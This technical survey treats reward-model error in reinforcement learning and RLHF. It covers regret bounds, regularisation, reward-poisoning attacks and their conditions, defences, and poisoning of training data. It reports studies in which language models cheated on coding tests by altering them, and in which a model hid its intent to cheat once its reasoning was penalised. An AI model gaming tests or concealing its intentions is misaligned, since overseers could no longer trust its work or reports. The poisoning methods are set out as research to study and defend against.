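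Bounding the loss through the learned values would give a much weaker guarantee. *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2026) proves that a system that has the correct immediate rewards but misestimates future value by up to v loses at most 2γv/(1 − γ). A reward error of ε can make those estimates wrong by ε/(1 − γ), so by this argument the loss could be as high as 2γε/(1 − γ)². At γ = 0.99, that is 99 times the direct bound.

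### What counts as a small change

The bound uses the largest error over all states and actions, including those that never appear in the data. A reward change that is small by another measure can be large by this one, and can then lead to a very bad policy.

Small changes in individual weights can add up to a large change in reward. Adding 0.001 to each of 10,000 weights raises the reward of a response by 10 if all its features equal 1. The change in a linear reward is at most the largest change in any weight times the sum of the features' absolute values. It is also at most the Euclidean length of the weight change times that of the feature vector. Limiting the change in the weights therefore limits the change in reward only if the features are limited too.

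A change in reward can also alter the best policy without affecting the fit to the training data. In the earlier example with three weights and two exact comparisons, adding half of the null-space vector (1.6, −1, 1) to the true weights gives (2.8, −1.5, 1), which still fits both comparisons exactly. But the reward for response c, which nobody compared with a, goes from 0.15 below that of a to 0.05 above it, so the system picks c.

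Average reward error on the data gives a useful limit on regret only when the data cover the responses the policies choose. Suppose neither the best policy nor the learned one chooses any response more than K times as often as it appears in the data. For a single choice, regret is then at most 2K times the average absolute error. K is very large when the learned policy favours a response that is rare in the data, as in the constructions of Fluri and colleagues.

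*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) proves a bound of this kind for sequences of decisions. It uses a distance called EPIC, which compares two rewards after removing differences, such as scale, that never affect the best policy. The regret is at most

16 · K · ‖r‖ · D / (1 − γ)

where D is the EPIC distance, ‖r‖ is the root-mean-square size of the true reward, and K again measures coverage. With K = 10, ‖r‖ = 1, D = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, this gives 160, which is more than the total from earning 1 at every step. *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (2024) also needs a coverage condition, even when the average squared error on the reference policy's responses falls as 1/n.

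Policies are often best compared by the share of the available reward they lose, and *STARC* (2023) proves that a small EPIC distance does not limit this share. For example, suppose two reward functions give the same large rewards to transitions that can never happen, but exactly opposite small rewards to those that can. If the distribution used to compute EPIC includes the impossible transitions, the shared large rewards make the distance close to zero, even though the best policy for one reward function is the worst for the other.

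### Near-ties when the reward is incomplete

A tie between policies is dangerous when the training reward leaves out something important. Suppose a coding system can either solve a problem or alter the tests so that they pass. The training reward is 1 in both cases, but the true reward is 1 for solving the problem and −1 for altering the tests. If altering the tests produces shorter code, a bonus of 0.001 for brevity makes the system cheat. This lowers the true reward by 2 but leaves the original training reward unchanged.

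This is consistent with the regret bound. The training reward for cheating was already off by 2 before anyone added the bonus, so the relevant ε is about 2, not 0.001. The bonus only determined whether the system would act on that error.

Xu proves a general condition under which such an omission makes a policy suboptimal. Let the true reward be the training reward plus a missing part, and take any policy that is optimal for the training reward. The policy is not optimal for the true reward if it sometimes reaches a state where some action is also optimal for the training reward but does better than the policy on the missing part. Taking that action would gain on the missing part without losing any training reward. The theorem does not bound how much true reward the policy loses.

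Developers can use the same sensitivity to get behaviour they want, by adding a reward that breaks ties between good and bad actions. One of Xu's examples is a method that teaches a model to reason at a requested length. It gives 1 for a correct answer and subtracts 0.0003 for every token above or below the target. The penalty favours whichever of two correct answers is closer to the target, but it is not always small. An answer 1,000 tokens too long loses 0.3, and a correct answer more than 3,333 tokens off target scores below a wrong answer of the requested length.

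### Observed failures of language models

Xu's theorems describe policies that are optimal for a given reward. Using the theorems to explain failures in trained language models is an interpretation, and Xu acknowledges that the theory still lacks systematic empirical tests.

The incomplete-reward theorem fits some cases well. In one experiment that Xu reviews, OpenAI's o3-mini models were trained on coding tasks with a grader that checked only whether tests passed, and attempts to cheat rose to nearly 80%. The grader gave cheating and honest solutions the same reward, as in the example above. But honest solutions were also optimal for that reward, so the theorem allows for cheating but doesn't predict it. The difficulty of the tasks and how the models explored during training presumably explain why they cheated.

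In another experiment, penalizing a model for reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat led it to cheat without revealing the intention. Xu interprets this as a jump between policies. But nobody measured how much the penalty changed the reward, and Xu says the change may have been substantial. A large change in reward can alter which policy is best even if no policies were tied for best before.

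Ties are a weaker explanation for the loss of instruction-following. Xu cites a study in which training on correct answers raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B from 13.6% to 28.4%, while the share of its answers that met every user constraint fell from 16.0% to 10.5%. Xu argues that the reward ignored the constraints, so answers that met them tied with answers that broke them. But under a KL penalty, two answers with equal reward keep the same relative odds as under the reference policy, so a tie alone would not make violations more common. Correct answers may have met the constraints less often to begin with, or training may have favoured violations for some other reason.

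A flawed reward can also make a policy worse when the policy changes smoothly. After one model was trained on human preferences, its ratings from people rose by 9.4 points while its true score fell by 1.8. A reward that favours persuasive mistakes is enough to produce this result.

### Combining several reward models

Developers often train one language model with several reward models, for example one for safety and another for helpfulness. Xu represents their combined effect as a weighted average:

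r(s, a) = w₁(s)·r₁(s, a) + … + w_N(s)·r_N(s, a)

The weights can depend on the state, but they are never negative and add up to 1. The average therefore cannot change by more than the largest change in any one reward, so the bounds on value and regret apply unchanged. The jump at ties also remains. If only one reward changes, averaging reduces the effect. For example, a change of 0.05 in a reward with weight 0.2 changes the average by only 0.01.

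Actions with the same average reward can score very differently on the individual rewards. Suppose safety and helpfulness each have weight 0.5. Refusing a request scores 1 for safety and 0 for helpfulness, and complying scores 0 and 1, so both average 0.5. If a revised safety model gives compliance 0.02 instead of 0, its average rises to 0.51 and the system switches from refusing to complying. Under the original rewards, the system's average is still 0.5, but its score on a benchmark that measured only safety would fall from 1 to 0.

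This model assumes that the weights stay fixed when the rewards change. Xu also notes that the best policy for the weighted average may not be the best for the actual training objective, which scores each response only with the reward model for its type of prompt.

To test sensitivity to small changes, Xu trained three models from a version of Qwen2.5-VL-72B-Instruct, a 72-billion-parameter model that handles images and text. The training prompts concerned safety, human values or general tasks, and each type had its own reward model. The second model differed from the first only in a slightly modified safety reward model. The third used the same reward models as the first but left out about 200 prompts that annotators had found hard to classify as unsafe or normal. Xu reports that each change caused large shifts in performance on safety and human-value benchmarks that differed from the training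 data.

These results are consistent with the theory, but they do not demonstrate a discontinuity. Xu does not report the size of the change to the safety reward model in any norm, and a slight revision may change some scores a lot. Xu also mentions no repeat runs, although training noise can make two runs with the same setup end differently. Testing for a discontinuity would require repeated runs with smaller and smaller changes to the reward, to see whether the difference in behaviour also shrinks.

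The training settings may also have increased the sensitivity. The KL coefficient was only 0.001, and rewards were normalised within groups of eight responses, which usually means subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by its standard deviation. If four responses scored 1.000 and four scored 1.001, normalisation would turn the scores into −1 and +1, just as it would if they had been 0 and 1. A tiny difference between near-tied responses can therefore affect an update as much as a large one.

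### How regularisation steadies the policy

A KL penalty replaces the jump with a continuous change. By the earlier formula, the odds between responses a and b are their odds under the reference policy times exp((r(a) − r(b))/β). If each reward changes by at most ε, the difference r(a) − r(b) changes by at most 2ε, so the odds change by a factor of at most

exp(2ε/β)

For ε = 0.05 and β = 0.1, this factor is e, or about 2.7, and it can raise a response's probability from 50% to 73%. With β = 0.01 it is about 22,000, which can raise the probability from 50% to 99.995%. The probability still changes continuously with the reward, but in practice the change is hardly different from a jump.

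Xu proves a related result for an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for spreading its probability and has the same effect as a KL penalty towards a uniform reference policy. If β is the strength of the bonus, then in any state the probability of any set of actions changes by at most

ε / (2β(1 − γ))

For a single choice with ε = 0.05 and β = 0.1, the bound on the change in probability is 0.25, close to the largest change that can occur, 0.245. With β = 0.01, the bound is 2.5, which is uninformative because a probability cannot change by more than 1. For long sequences with γ = 0.99 and β = 0.1, the bound is informative only when ε is below 0.002.

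The drawback of this stability is that the policy gives some probability to worse responses. Suppose one response has a reward of 1, all the others have a reward of 0, and the reference policy gives each the same probability. The table shows how much average reward the policy loses compared with always choosing the best response.

| β | Largest factor by which odds change when ε = 0.05 | Loss with 1,000 poor responses | Loss with 1,000,000 poor responses |
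|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 0.997 | 1.000 |
| 0.1 | 2.7 | 0.043 | 0.978 |
| 0.01 | 22,000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

If the best response has probability p under the reference policy, a KL penalty with weight β reduces the expected reward by at most β·log(1/p). When the learned reward is within ε of the true one everywhere, the regret for a single choice is at most 2ε without the penalty and 2ε + β·log(1/p) with it. The penalty therefore isn't needed to protect value when the error is small everywhere, but it still makes the policy less sensitive to small changes in reward.

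If developers want to stay close to the reference policy for its own sake, the relevant loss is instead in the penalised objective, which includes the KL penalty. This loss is at most ε²/(2β) and also at most 2ε. For ε = 0.05 and β = 0.1, the first bound is 0.0125 and the second is 0.1. *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* criticises earlier proofs for neglecting the effect of the KL term.

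A penalty can protect value when the learned reward is much too high for a few rare responses. *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust* (2021) links regularisation to the worst case over a set of possible rewards. For a single choice, the penalised objective equals the lowest average of r(y) − u(y) the policy could receive, where u(y) is the overestimate for response y. The worst case covers every u for which the average of exp(u(y)/β) under the reference policy is at most 1. This condition allows larger overestimates on rarer responses, up to β·log(1/p) for a response with reference probability p. With β = 0.1 and p equal to one in a million, the limit is 1.38, which is below the overestimate of 2.84 in the earlier example with an equally rare harmful response.

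## Which linear problems an adversary can redirect at low cost

An adversary who can edit a linear reward model may be able to reverse its preference between two responses while barely changing any single weight. If z is again the feature difference between responses a and b, the score gap between them is θ·z, and changing every weight by η moves it by at most η times the sum of the absolute entries of z. The adversary reaches this limit by lowering each weight where z is positive and raising it where z is negative. The smallest change per weight that makes b score as well as a is therefore

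η = (θ·z) / (|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |z_d|)

Suppose there are 10,000 feature differences of size 0.01 and the gap is 0.5. The sizes sum to 100, so η is 0.5/100 = 0.005. Independent random changes of size η would mostly cancel, typically moving the gap by only about 0.005. The adversary's chosen changes move it by the full 0.5, which is √d = 100 times as much.

If the gap stays at 0.5 and the Euclidean length of z stays at 1, η is 0.05 with 100 features and 0.0005 with a million. The Euclidean length of the whole change is 0.5 regardless of the number of features, which is half the length of a weight vector of length 1. The change is therefore small only when measured by its largest entry.

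Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy used the same sum in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) to explain why a neural network can misclassify an image after changes too small for a person to see. They argued that networks behave linearly enough for many tiny changes to add up. They changed the inputs rather than the weights, but the arithmetic is the same because a linear score multiplies the two.

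### Changing rewards while a system learns

An adversary with no access to a system's weights may still be able to alter the rewards it learns from, which researchers call reward poisoning. The cost of the attack depends on how often the adversary has to intervene and how large each change is.

*When Are Linear Stochastic Bandits Attackable?* (Wang, Xu and Wang, 2021) studies the simplest version. In a linear bandit, a learner chooses an option x from a fixed list in each of T rounds and receives a reward of θ·x plus noise. The adversary sees the choice and can change the reward before it reaches the learner, at a total cost equal to the sum of the absolute changes. A no-regret learner's total regret grows more slowly than T. A problem is attackable if, for any no-regret learner, an adversary can get a target option chosen in all but a vanishing share of rounds at a total cost that also grows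 more slowly than T. For example, a cost of √T is 100 over 10,000 rounds and 1,000 over a million, so the average cost per round falls from 0.01 to 0.001.

The adversary cannot keep changing the target's reward and still keep the total change small, because the learner will choose the target in nearly every round. It has to make the rival options look worse instead. But all the options share the same weights, so accurate information about the target also limits what the learner can estimate for its rivals.

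Wang and colleagues give an example with three options whose features are (0, 1), (1, 2) and (−1, 2). The true weights are (1, 1), so the rewards are 1, 3 and 1. Suppose the first option is the target. From its unaltered rewards, the learner can tell that the second weight is 1. If the learner estimates the first weight as α, the other two options' estimated rewards are 2 + α and 2 − α. These add up to 4, so at least one is 2 or more, which is higher than the target's reward of 1. Without the third option, α = −2 would reduce the second option's estimated reward to 0, and the attack would work.

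If the weights can take any size, a low-cost attack is impossible exactly when some weighted average of the rivals' feature vectors is a multiple of the target's and earns at least as much as the target. In the example, the average of the two rivals' feature vectors is (0, 2), which is twice the target's and earns 2. Any weights that preserve the target's reward also preserve this average's reward, so at least one rival must still beat the target.

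Giving every feature vector the same length therefore removes this protection for any target with a positive reward. An average of vectors of length 1 cannot be longer than 1, so an average that points in the target's direction earns less than the target. Wang and colleagues gave all 30 options in their simulations feature vectors of length 1 and redrew each problem until it was attackable. The simulations therefore tested whether attacks succeed on attackable problems, but did not measure how common robust problems are.

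Over 10,000 rounds, the attacks succeeded against both LinUCB, a standard algorithm, and another algorithm designed to withstand corrupted rewards. Attacking the second algorithm took a larger total change to the rewards, and it chose the target less often. Wang and colleagues also prove that the adversary does not need to know the true weights. Without them, the total change over T rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, is of order T^(3/4) for LinUCB and T^(4/5) for the more robust algorithm, or 1,000 and about 1,600 at T = 10,000. The robust algorithm's guarantee covers only total changes below order √T, so this result does not contradict it.

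### The condition for a sequence of decisions

*When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) extends this analysis to a linear Markov decision process (MDP). The learner goes through T episodes of H steps each. At each step, the reward and the probabilities of the next states are linear in d features of the current state and the learner's action. Feature vectors have length at most 1, and the reward weight vector at each step has length at most √d.

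In the main analysis, the adversary knows the environment and wants the learner to follow a target policy. It sees each state, action and reward, and can replace the reward r with another value r̂. The cost adds up every change over all T episodes:

C = Σ (over episodes) Σ (over steps) |r − r̂|

Their test is a convex program, a kind of optimisation problem that standard software can solve efficiently. It searches for new reward weights at each step that give the largest margin ε under three constraints:

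- In every state that the target policy visits, the target action's Q-value under the new weights is at least ε higher than that of any other action.
- In those states, the target action earns the same reward under the new weights as under the true ones.
- The weight vector at each step still has length at most √d.

The problem is attackable exactly when the largest possible margin, ε*, is positive. The target policy can be far worse than the best policy, so the attack doesn't require a tie between policies.

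In a one-step example with two features, the true weights are (0.8, 0), the weight vector can have length at most √2, and the target has features (0.4, 0), so its reward is 0.32. Keeping this reward fixes the first weight at 0.8. The length limit then allows the second weight to take any value between −1.17 and 1.17, because 0.8² + 1.17² is about 2.

| Rival's features | Rival's true reward | Lowest reward the new weights can give it | Largest margin for the target |
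|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0) | 0.64 | 0.64 | −0.32 |
| (0.8, 0.5) | 0.64 | 0.06 | 0.26 |

The first rival's feature vector is exactly twice the target's, so its reward is always twice the target's. The second rival also has a feature that the target lacks, so the adversary can lower the weight on that feature without affecting the target's reward.

### Why the sign of the margin decides

If ε* is positive, the adversary can leave the rewards alone while the learner follows the target policy and use the new weights whenever it departs from that policy. The learner's rewards are then consistent with an environment in which the target policy is best. Each episode with a departure adds at least ε* to the learner's regret in that environment, so a learner with total regret R can depart in at most R/ε* episodes. R grows more slowly than T and each change has a limited size, so the total size of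 the changes also grows more slowly than T.

For the other direction, Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues need only one no-regret learner that resists every attack whose total change to the rewards is small. They use LSVI-UCB, which estimates Q-values by regression, adds a bonus for uncertainty and takes the action with the highest total. If such an attack made LSVI-UCB follow the target policy in nearly every episode, the number of observations of each action that policy takes would be proportional to T, and the total change to the rewards would be too small to affect their averages. The Q-value estimates for these actions would then approach the true values, and their bonuses would approach zero.

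The learner would still be choosing the target actions, so no rival's estimate plus bonus could be higher than the target's. Because bonuses are never negative, the rivals' estimates could not be higher in the limit either. The learner's estimates would therefore give weights that satisfy the program with a margin of at least zero, which is impossible if ε* is negative.

The detailed proof covers only negative ε*, and the paper gives a shorter argument for ε* = 0. The proof uses a version of LSVI-UCB whose ridge penalty grows over time to keep the estimated weights within the length limit. This version is still no-regret, with regret of order T^(3/4).

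A problem is robust here if at least one ordinary learner resists low-cost attacks, even if others do not. In the two-feature example, a learner that ignores the features and keeps a separate average reward for each option cannot use the fact that the rival at (0.8, 0) must earn twice as much as the target. An adversary can therefore lower the rival's reward and leave the target's unchanged. Protection requires both a learner that uses the linear structure and a reward that has that structure.

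### Low total cost and large individual changes

In the two-feature example, the adversary lowers the reward of the rival at (0.8, 0.5) by 0.58, from 0.64 to 0.06 (a 91% cut), each time the learner chooses it. The total change is small because the learner soon stops choosing the rival. If the learner's regret is √T, it chooses the rival at most 380 times in 10,000 rounds, for a total change of at most about 220. In a million rounds, these limits rise to 3,800 choices and a total change of about 2,200, so the average change per round falls from 0.022 to 0.0022.

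Smaller changes could increase the total cost. The adversary has to lower the rival's reward by more than 0.32 for the target to look better. A change of 0.33 leaves a margin of only 0.01, so the learner takes much longer to tell the two options apart, and the bound on the total cost is about 15 times higher.

When the rival is at (0.8, 0), a learner that uses the linear structure prefers the target only if it estimates the first weight as negative. To produce that estimate, the adversary would have to reduce the target's reward from 0.32 to below zero in nearly every round. Over 10,000 rounds the reductions total about 3,200, and the total grows in proportion to T.

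Zhang and colleagues (2020) had earlier studied how large each change must be in tabular problems, which are small enough to list every state and action. According to Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues, an attack is possible if the adversary can change each reward by more than (1 + γ)/2 times the largest Q-value lead that any rival has over the target action. The formula in the previous section for recovering rewards from Q-values explains this threshold. Raising the target actions' Q-values by q and lowering their rivals' by q closes a lead of 2q and requires changing each reward by at most (1 + γ)q. With γ = 0.99 and a lead of 0.1, the threshold is 0.0995.

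In a tabular problem, each state-action pair has its own feature, so changing a rival's reward never affects the target's. Only a limit on reward size can then prevent a low-cost attack. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues mention one such case from an earlier paper by Rangi and colleagues, where ε* is −0.1.

### Why extra features give an adversary room

Adding a feature can make a robust problem attackable, even if the feature has no effect on the true reward. In the three-option example, suppose both rivals have a value of 1 on a third feature, the target has 0, and the feature's true weight is 0. The true rewards are still 1, 3 and 1. But an adversary can mislead a learner into estimating the third weight as −2.5. The rivals then appear to earn 0.5 and −1.5, so the target, at 1, looks best. For the adversary, the extra feature works like a null space, because its weight does not affect the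 target's reward.

In general, the adversary needs a direction perpendicular to the target's features that lowers every rival's reward. The geometry is the same as for separable choices, but with one fewer dimension because the direction must be perpendicular to the target's features. If the rivals' features point in random directions and the number of features, d, is large, Cover's result implies that such a direction almost certainly exists when there are fewer than about 2(d − 1) rivals. With 4,096 features, that is about 8,200 rivals. A limit on the length of the weights can still prevent the attack if the rivals' rewards would have to fall too far.

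More features don't always help the adversary. If each of a rival's feature values is twice the target's, the rival's reward is twice the target's under any linear weights, whatever d is. A feature that varies only among the rivals, with some above zero and others below, may also help little, because changing its weight lowers some rivals' rewards and raises others'.

### Tests on simulated control tasks

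Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues tested the program on four standard simulated environments. Few realistic environments are linear in obvious features, so they used CTRL, which trains neural networks to find features in which the environment is approximately linear. Because the learned features differ from run to run, they repeated the training for each environment until they had 100 versions that the program classified as attackable and 100 as robust. They then attacked a learner in each version for up to 20,000 episodes.

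The table shows how often the outcome matched the program's prediction. The cost measure compares the total cost with a straight line fitted to the first 500 time steps. The prediction is that the cost will stay mostly below this line for an attackable version and will not for a robust one.

| Environment | Target behaviour | Attackable: cost slowed | Attackable: target learned | Robust: cost did not slow | Robust: target not learned |
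|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake | Never reach the goal | 100% | 98% | 100% | 93% |
| Half-Cheetah | Run backwards | 100% | 100% | 94% | 91% |
| MountainCar | Head for the wrong hill | 100% | 98% | 92% | 88% |
| Pendulum | Hold at 90 degrees | 100% | 97% | 95% | 93% |

The program separated the two groups well, although the learner still adopted the target behaviour in 12% of the MountainCar versions classified as robust. The cost measure is weaker evidence for the theorem than the percentages suggest, because a cost that settled into steady growth at a slightly lower rate would also fall below the line while still being proportional to the number of episodes.

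The classifications also apply to the learned features, not to the underlying tasks. The same running robot can be attackable with the features from one training run and robust with those from another. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no guarantee for the original environment. In a related set of runs, they stopped training early and tuned the settings by hand to obtain both classifications, so some robust versions may have had poorly trained features. Such features could make any policy harder to learn, including the adversary's.

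They also measured how errors in the inputs affect the program, using synthetic problems with 20 states, 5 actions and 10 features. When ε* was more than 0.1 from zero, noise in the reward weights rarely changed its sign, and accuracy stayed at 98% or higher. When ε* was within 0.1 of zero, accuracy fell from 94% at a noise level of 0.05 to 60% at 0.2. Noise in the transition probabilities never changed the sign, but even a little noise in the features often did. This sensitivity to feature noise is a serious limitation for neural models, which learn their features.

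### Choosing a policy when the rewards may be poisoned

A learner that suspects poisoning can look for a policy that does well under every true reward consistent with what it observes. *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning* (Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) develops such a defence for tabular problems. The adversary in this paper alters the whole reward function before learning begins, making the smallest change, in Euclidean length, that gives its target policy a lead of at least ε over every other deterministic policy. Unlike the adversary with a sublinear budget, it can raise the target policy's rewards as well as lower other policies' rewards.

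For example, suppose option a has a true reward of 1 and option c has 0, and the adversary wants c to lead by 0.1. The smallest sufficient change lowers a to 0.45 and raises c to 0.55. A learner without a defence then always chooses c and earns a true reward of 0.

The defended learner also sees rewards of 0.45 and 0.55, and assumes that an adversary may have stopped as soon as c led by 0.1. The true rewards could then be 0.45 + k and 0.55 − k for any k of zero or more. If the learner chooses a with probability p, its true expected reward is

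0.55 − 0.1p + k(2p − 1)

If p is below one half, a large k makes the reward arbitrarily low. If p is at least one half, the worst case is k = 0, where the reward is 0.55 − 0.1p. The best choice is therefore p = 0.5, which guarantees a reward of 0.5 for every k. Here k is 0.55, and the learner earns 0.5 instead of 0.

For longer problems, the defence identifies every policy that differs from the target in one action and trails it by exactly ε. These are the comparisons that the adversary may have altered. It then maximises the poisoned reward, but only over policies for which undoing any of these possible alterations could not lower the total reward. Banihashem and colleagues prove that the resulting policy satisfies

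true score ≥ score under the poisoned rewards

where a policy's score is its expected total discounted reward multiplied by 1 − γ. The learner can calculate the right-hand side, so it has a guaranteed minimum without knowing the true rewards. The guarantee does not say that the policy is close to the best one, or even that it always beats the adversary's target. Banihashem and colleagues show that if a further condition on the policies fails, some true rewards make the defended policy worse than the target.

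In a four-state chain, the target policy had a true score of −0.42, the defended policy 0.03 and the best possible policy 0.34. The defence also improved the score in a nine-state navigation task and an 18-state grid, as long as the learner did not underestimate ε.

The learner usually does not know ε and must assume an upper limit. If the limit is too low, the defence detects nothing and returns the target policy. An adversary can exploit this by choosing a larger lead, though this requires changing the rewards more. If the limit is high enough and an attack has taken place, the defence works as well as if the learner knew ε exactly. But if there has been no attack, a high limit can reduce the learner's reward. In the two-option example, if 0.45 and 0.55 were the true rewards, the defence would lower the learner's reward from 0.55 to 0.50.

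The defence also relies on the adversary making the smallest possible change, which leaves the leads of exactly ε that the defence uses. Random noise added after the attack makes these leads inexact. In tests averaged over 100 runs, such noise reduced the benefit of the defence more than noise added before the attack, though the defended policy still outperformed the target policy. Accepting leads only approximately equal to ε helped when there was noise, but could lower the score when there was none. Banihashem and colleagues left for future work the extension to large problems, where a learner has to estimate rewards or values from features.

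## Corrupted training data and the number of parameters

A few bad records can do a lot of damage in a large data set if they all concern the same feature. Suppose a reward model has one weight for each of 500 kinds of response and is trained on 200 scores per kind, or 100,000 in total. An adversary who changes 100 scores corrupts only 0.1% of the data, but if all 100 are for one kind of response, half the scores for that kind are false. In general, if d features share the data evenly and no two occur together, corrupting a fraction ε of the data set can corrupt a fraction dε of the data on one feature.

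Collecting more data in the same way doesn't help, because the number of records the adversary can change grows too. With ten million scores, each kind of response has 20,000, and the adversary can change 10,000 of them.

### A loss that no learner can avoid

*Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) turns this argument into a lower bound. In offline reinforcement learning, a system learns from a fixed data set instead of trying actions itself. The environment is a linear MDP with d features and H steps, and the adversary can replace any fraction ε of the records. No learner can guarantee, with probability above 1/4, a loss below order dHε on every such problem. This holds even if the adversary alters only rewards, and even if the learner decides beforehand how to divide the data among actions.

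The proof compares two explanations of the same data. In the example with 500 kinds of response, suppose each score is 0 or 1, and the scores average 0.75 for one kind, c, and 0.5 for another, a. Either the data is clean and c is better, or the adversary changed 100 of c's scores from 0 to 1, in which case c's true average is 0.25 and a is better. Whichever kind the learner picks, it loses 0.25, which is dε/2, under one of the two explanations. If it repeats the mistake at each of H steps, it loses dHε/2.

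Once dε reaches 1, the adversary can replace all the data about one feature. With 4,096 such features and 33,000 records, that means replacing about eight records. *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (2023) gives another example where the adversary again alters only rewards. One end state among many yields a rare reward, and the adversary erases every instance of that reward from the data, so the learner cannot tell that state from the others.

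Zhang and colleagues also show that a learner using robust regression nearly matches the lower bound if the data vary in every direction. Apart from factors for noise and H, its loss from corruption is of order ε/ξ, where ξ is the mean squared size of the features in the direction where they vary least. Feature vectors have length at most 1, so ξ is at most 1/d and ε/ξ is at least dε. Uneven coverage lowers ξ and increases the loss.

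As in the constructions of Fluri and colleagues, the average error can be small even when the policy does badly. In the example, the estimate for c is wrong by 0.5, but c makes up only 1/500 of the data, so the average absolute error is 0.001, the same as ε. Classical robust statistics has error bounds that do not grow with dimension partly because they often apply to this kind of average.

The full factor of d also depends on features never occurring together. Suppose instead that 500 features vary independently in every record with variance 1, and that there are far more records than features. If an adversary changes by 1 each the 0.1% of scores that most affect the fit, the least-squares weight vector moves by a length of about 0.0036, and the predicted reward of a typical response changes by about the same amount. The predicted reward changes by 0.08 for a response of typical length,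 √500, that points exactly along the error. The worst case here grows as √d instead of d because each weight is estimated from all the data, so the adversary cannot corrupt a large share of the data behind any one weight by changing only a few scores.

When the data do not cover every direction, the learner also needs an estimate of how much of the data may be corrupt. Suppose 1% of the data concern option a, with an average score of 1, and the rest concern option b, with an average score of 0.5. If up to 1% of the data may be false, a's true average could be 0, so a pessimistic learner given that limit picks b. But a learner guaranteed to find the best option in clean data must pick a, which scores 0.5 less than b if the data were corrupt and a's true average is 0. Zhang and colleagues prove that no learner can do well in both cases without information about which case applies.

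*Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2024) extends the analysis to preference data and uses the earlier robust algorithm as a component. One of its guarantees for linear MDPs requires a sample size of at least order H^(3/2)·d⁵/ε³. With one step (H = 1), ten features (d = 10) and ε = 0.1, that is 100 million samples, ignoring constant factors.

### Extrapolating from a slightly wrong model

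Dimension can amplify errors even when the data is uncorrupted. Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz (2019), in *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL*, assume that every action's true reward lies within ε of a linear function of its d features. A learner can query an action and see its exact reward, but there are too many to query them all.

Suppose the learner queries d actions, each with a different feature equal to 1 and the rest equal to 0. Each reward may be ε higher than the linear function predicts, so each estimated weight may be ε too high. If they all are, the predicted reward for an unqueried action whose features all equal 1/√d is too high by d · ε/√d = ε√d.

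With well-chosen queries, the error never gets much worse than this. About 4d·log log d queries are enough to find an action whose reward is within 2ε(1 + √(2d)) of the best. For ε = 0.001 and d = 10,000, that is about 89,000 queries and a loss of at most about 0.28. Guaranteeing a much smaller loss can be infeasible. For some sets of actions, a learner would need more than 10^135 queries to guarantee a loss of 0.002.

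Finding the good action can take so many queries because a high-dimensional space contains an enormous number of nearly perpendicular directions. Suppose that each action's features point in a different one of these directions and that only one action has a reward. A weight vector pointing along that action's features predicts its reward correctly and predicts almost zero for the rest, so the linear assumption holds to within ε. Yet querying the other actions reveals almost nothing about which one is good.

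This is consistent with the earlier bound of 2ε/(1 − γ), or 2ε for a single choice, on the loss from a small reward error. That bound applies to a planner that knows the perturbed reward of every action. Here the learner knows only the rewards it has queried. The factor of √d comes from extrapolating to the others, and a learner that queried every action would lose nothing.

The factor also disappears if the learner only has to predict well on average, for actions drawn from the same distribution as its training data. The mean squared error is then of order d/n + ε². For sequences of decisions, Lattimore and colleagues prove a bound of order ε√d/(1 − γ)², where ε is now the error in a linear approximation of each policy's Q-values.

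### One extreme point in an undefended regression

In *The poison of dimensionality*, Hoang (2024) studies how many poisoned training points an adversary needs to control a regression with d weights. Here H is the number of honest points, not the number of steps, and P is the number of poisoned points. The adversary can choose both the features and the label of each poisoned point.

A single corrupted point can move the weights of an ordinary linear regression anywhere if an adversary can choose its features and label freely. Training ends where the gradients of all the points sum to zero, and each point's gradient is its prediction error times its feature vector. The adversary can therefore pick any weights and add a point whose gradient cancels the clean points' gradients there. For example, 100 clean points with feature 1 and label 1 give a weight of 1. Adding one point with feature 100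 and label −100 changes the weight to −0.98.

Hoang states the same result for logistic regression, which Bradley-Terry reward models use, but the proof does not work in that case. The label can only be 0 or 1, and the gradient is the feature vector times the difference between the predicted probability and the label. If a poisoned point agrees with the target weights α, larger features make the prediction more certain, which shrinks that difference. The inner product of α and a single point's negative gradient therefore cannot exceed 0.28, however extreme the point is.

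One extreme point can still shrink the weights almost to zero or turn them by nearly 90°, but reversing them takes far more points. Suppose the reward differences in honest comparisons are normal with a standard deviation of 1, so that people pick the better response 67% of the time. At the reversed weights, each honest comparison pulls the weights back with an average strength of 0.41 on the same scale. An adversary therefore needs at least 1.5 poisoned comparisons for every honest one.

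### Why robust averaging fails in high dimension

Developers can defend a regression against poisoned data by replacing the average gradient with a robust estimate, such as a clipped mean or a geometric median. A clipped mean shortens every gradient that exceeds a set length before averaging. A geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the gradients. When clean points outnumber poisoned ones, an adversary cannot set either estimate to an arbitrary value.

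Hoang's main theorem says that an adversary may nevertheless control the weights. It assumes that the honest features are isotropic, that d is at least 1,024 and H at least 6,272·d·ln d, and that

d ≥ 169·H²/P²

When this condition holds, then for any target weights, with probability at least 1 − 2/d, there are P poisoned points that make the robust gradient zero at the target. With one poisoned point for every 100 honest ones, the condition holds for models with about 1.7 million weights or more.

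The geometric median shows why dimension matters. Each gradient pulls the median towards itself with a strength of 1, however far away it is. If the P poisoned points already fit the target weights, their gradients at those weights are zero, and together they can hold the median at zero against a pull of up to P. The attack therefore succeeds when the pulls from the clean points add up to a vector no longer than P.

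In high dimension, honest gradients are nearly perpendicular to one another and to the direction that would correct the weights. For noiseless linear regression with normal features, on average about 0.8/√d of each gradient's length lies in that direction. The sum of the H honest gradients is therefore about 0.8H/√d in that direction, plus a random part of about √H. The next table uses these figures for 100,000 honest points.

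| Number of weights d | Poisoned points needed | As a share of honest points |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8,000 | 8% |
| 10,000 | 860 | 0.9% |
| 1,000,000 | 330 | 0.3% |

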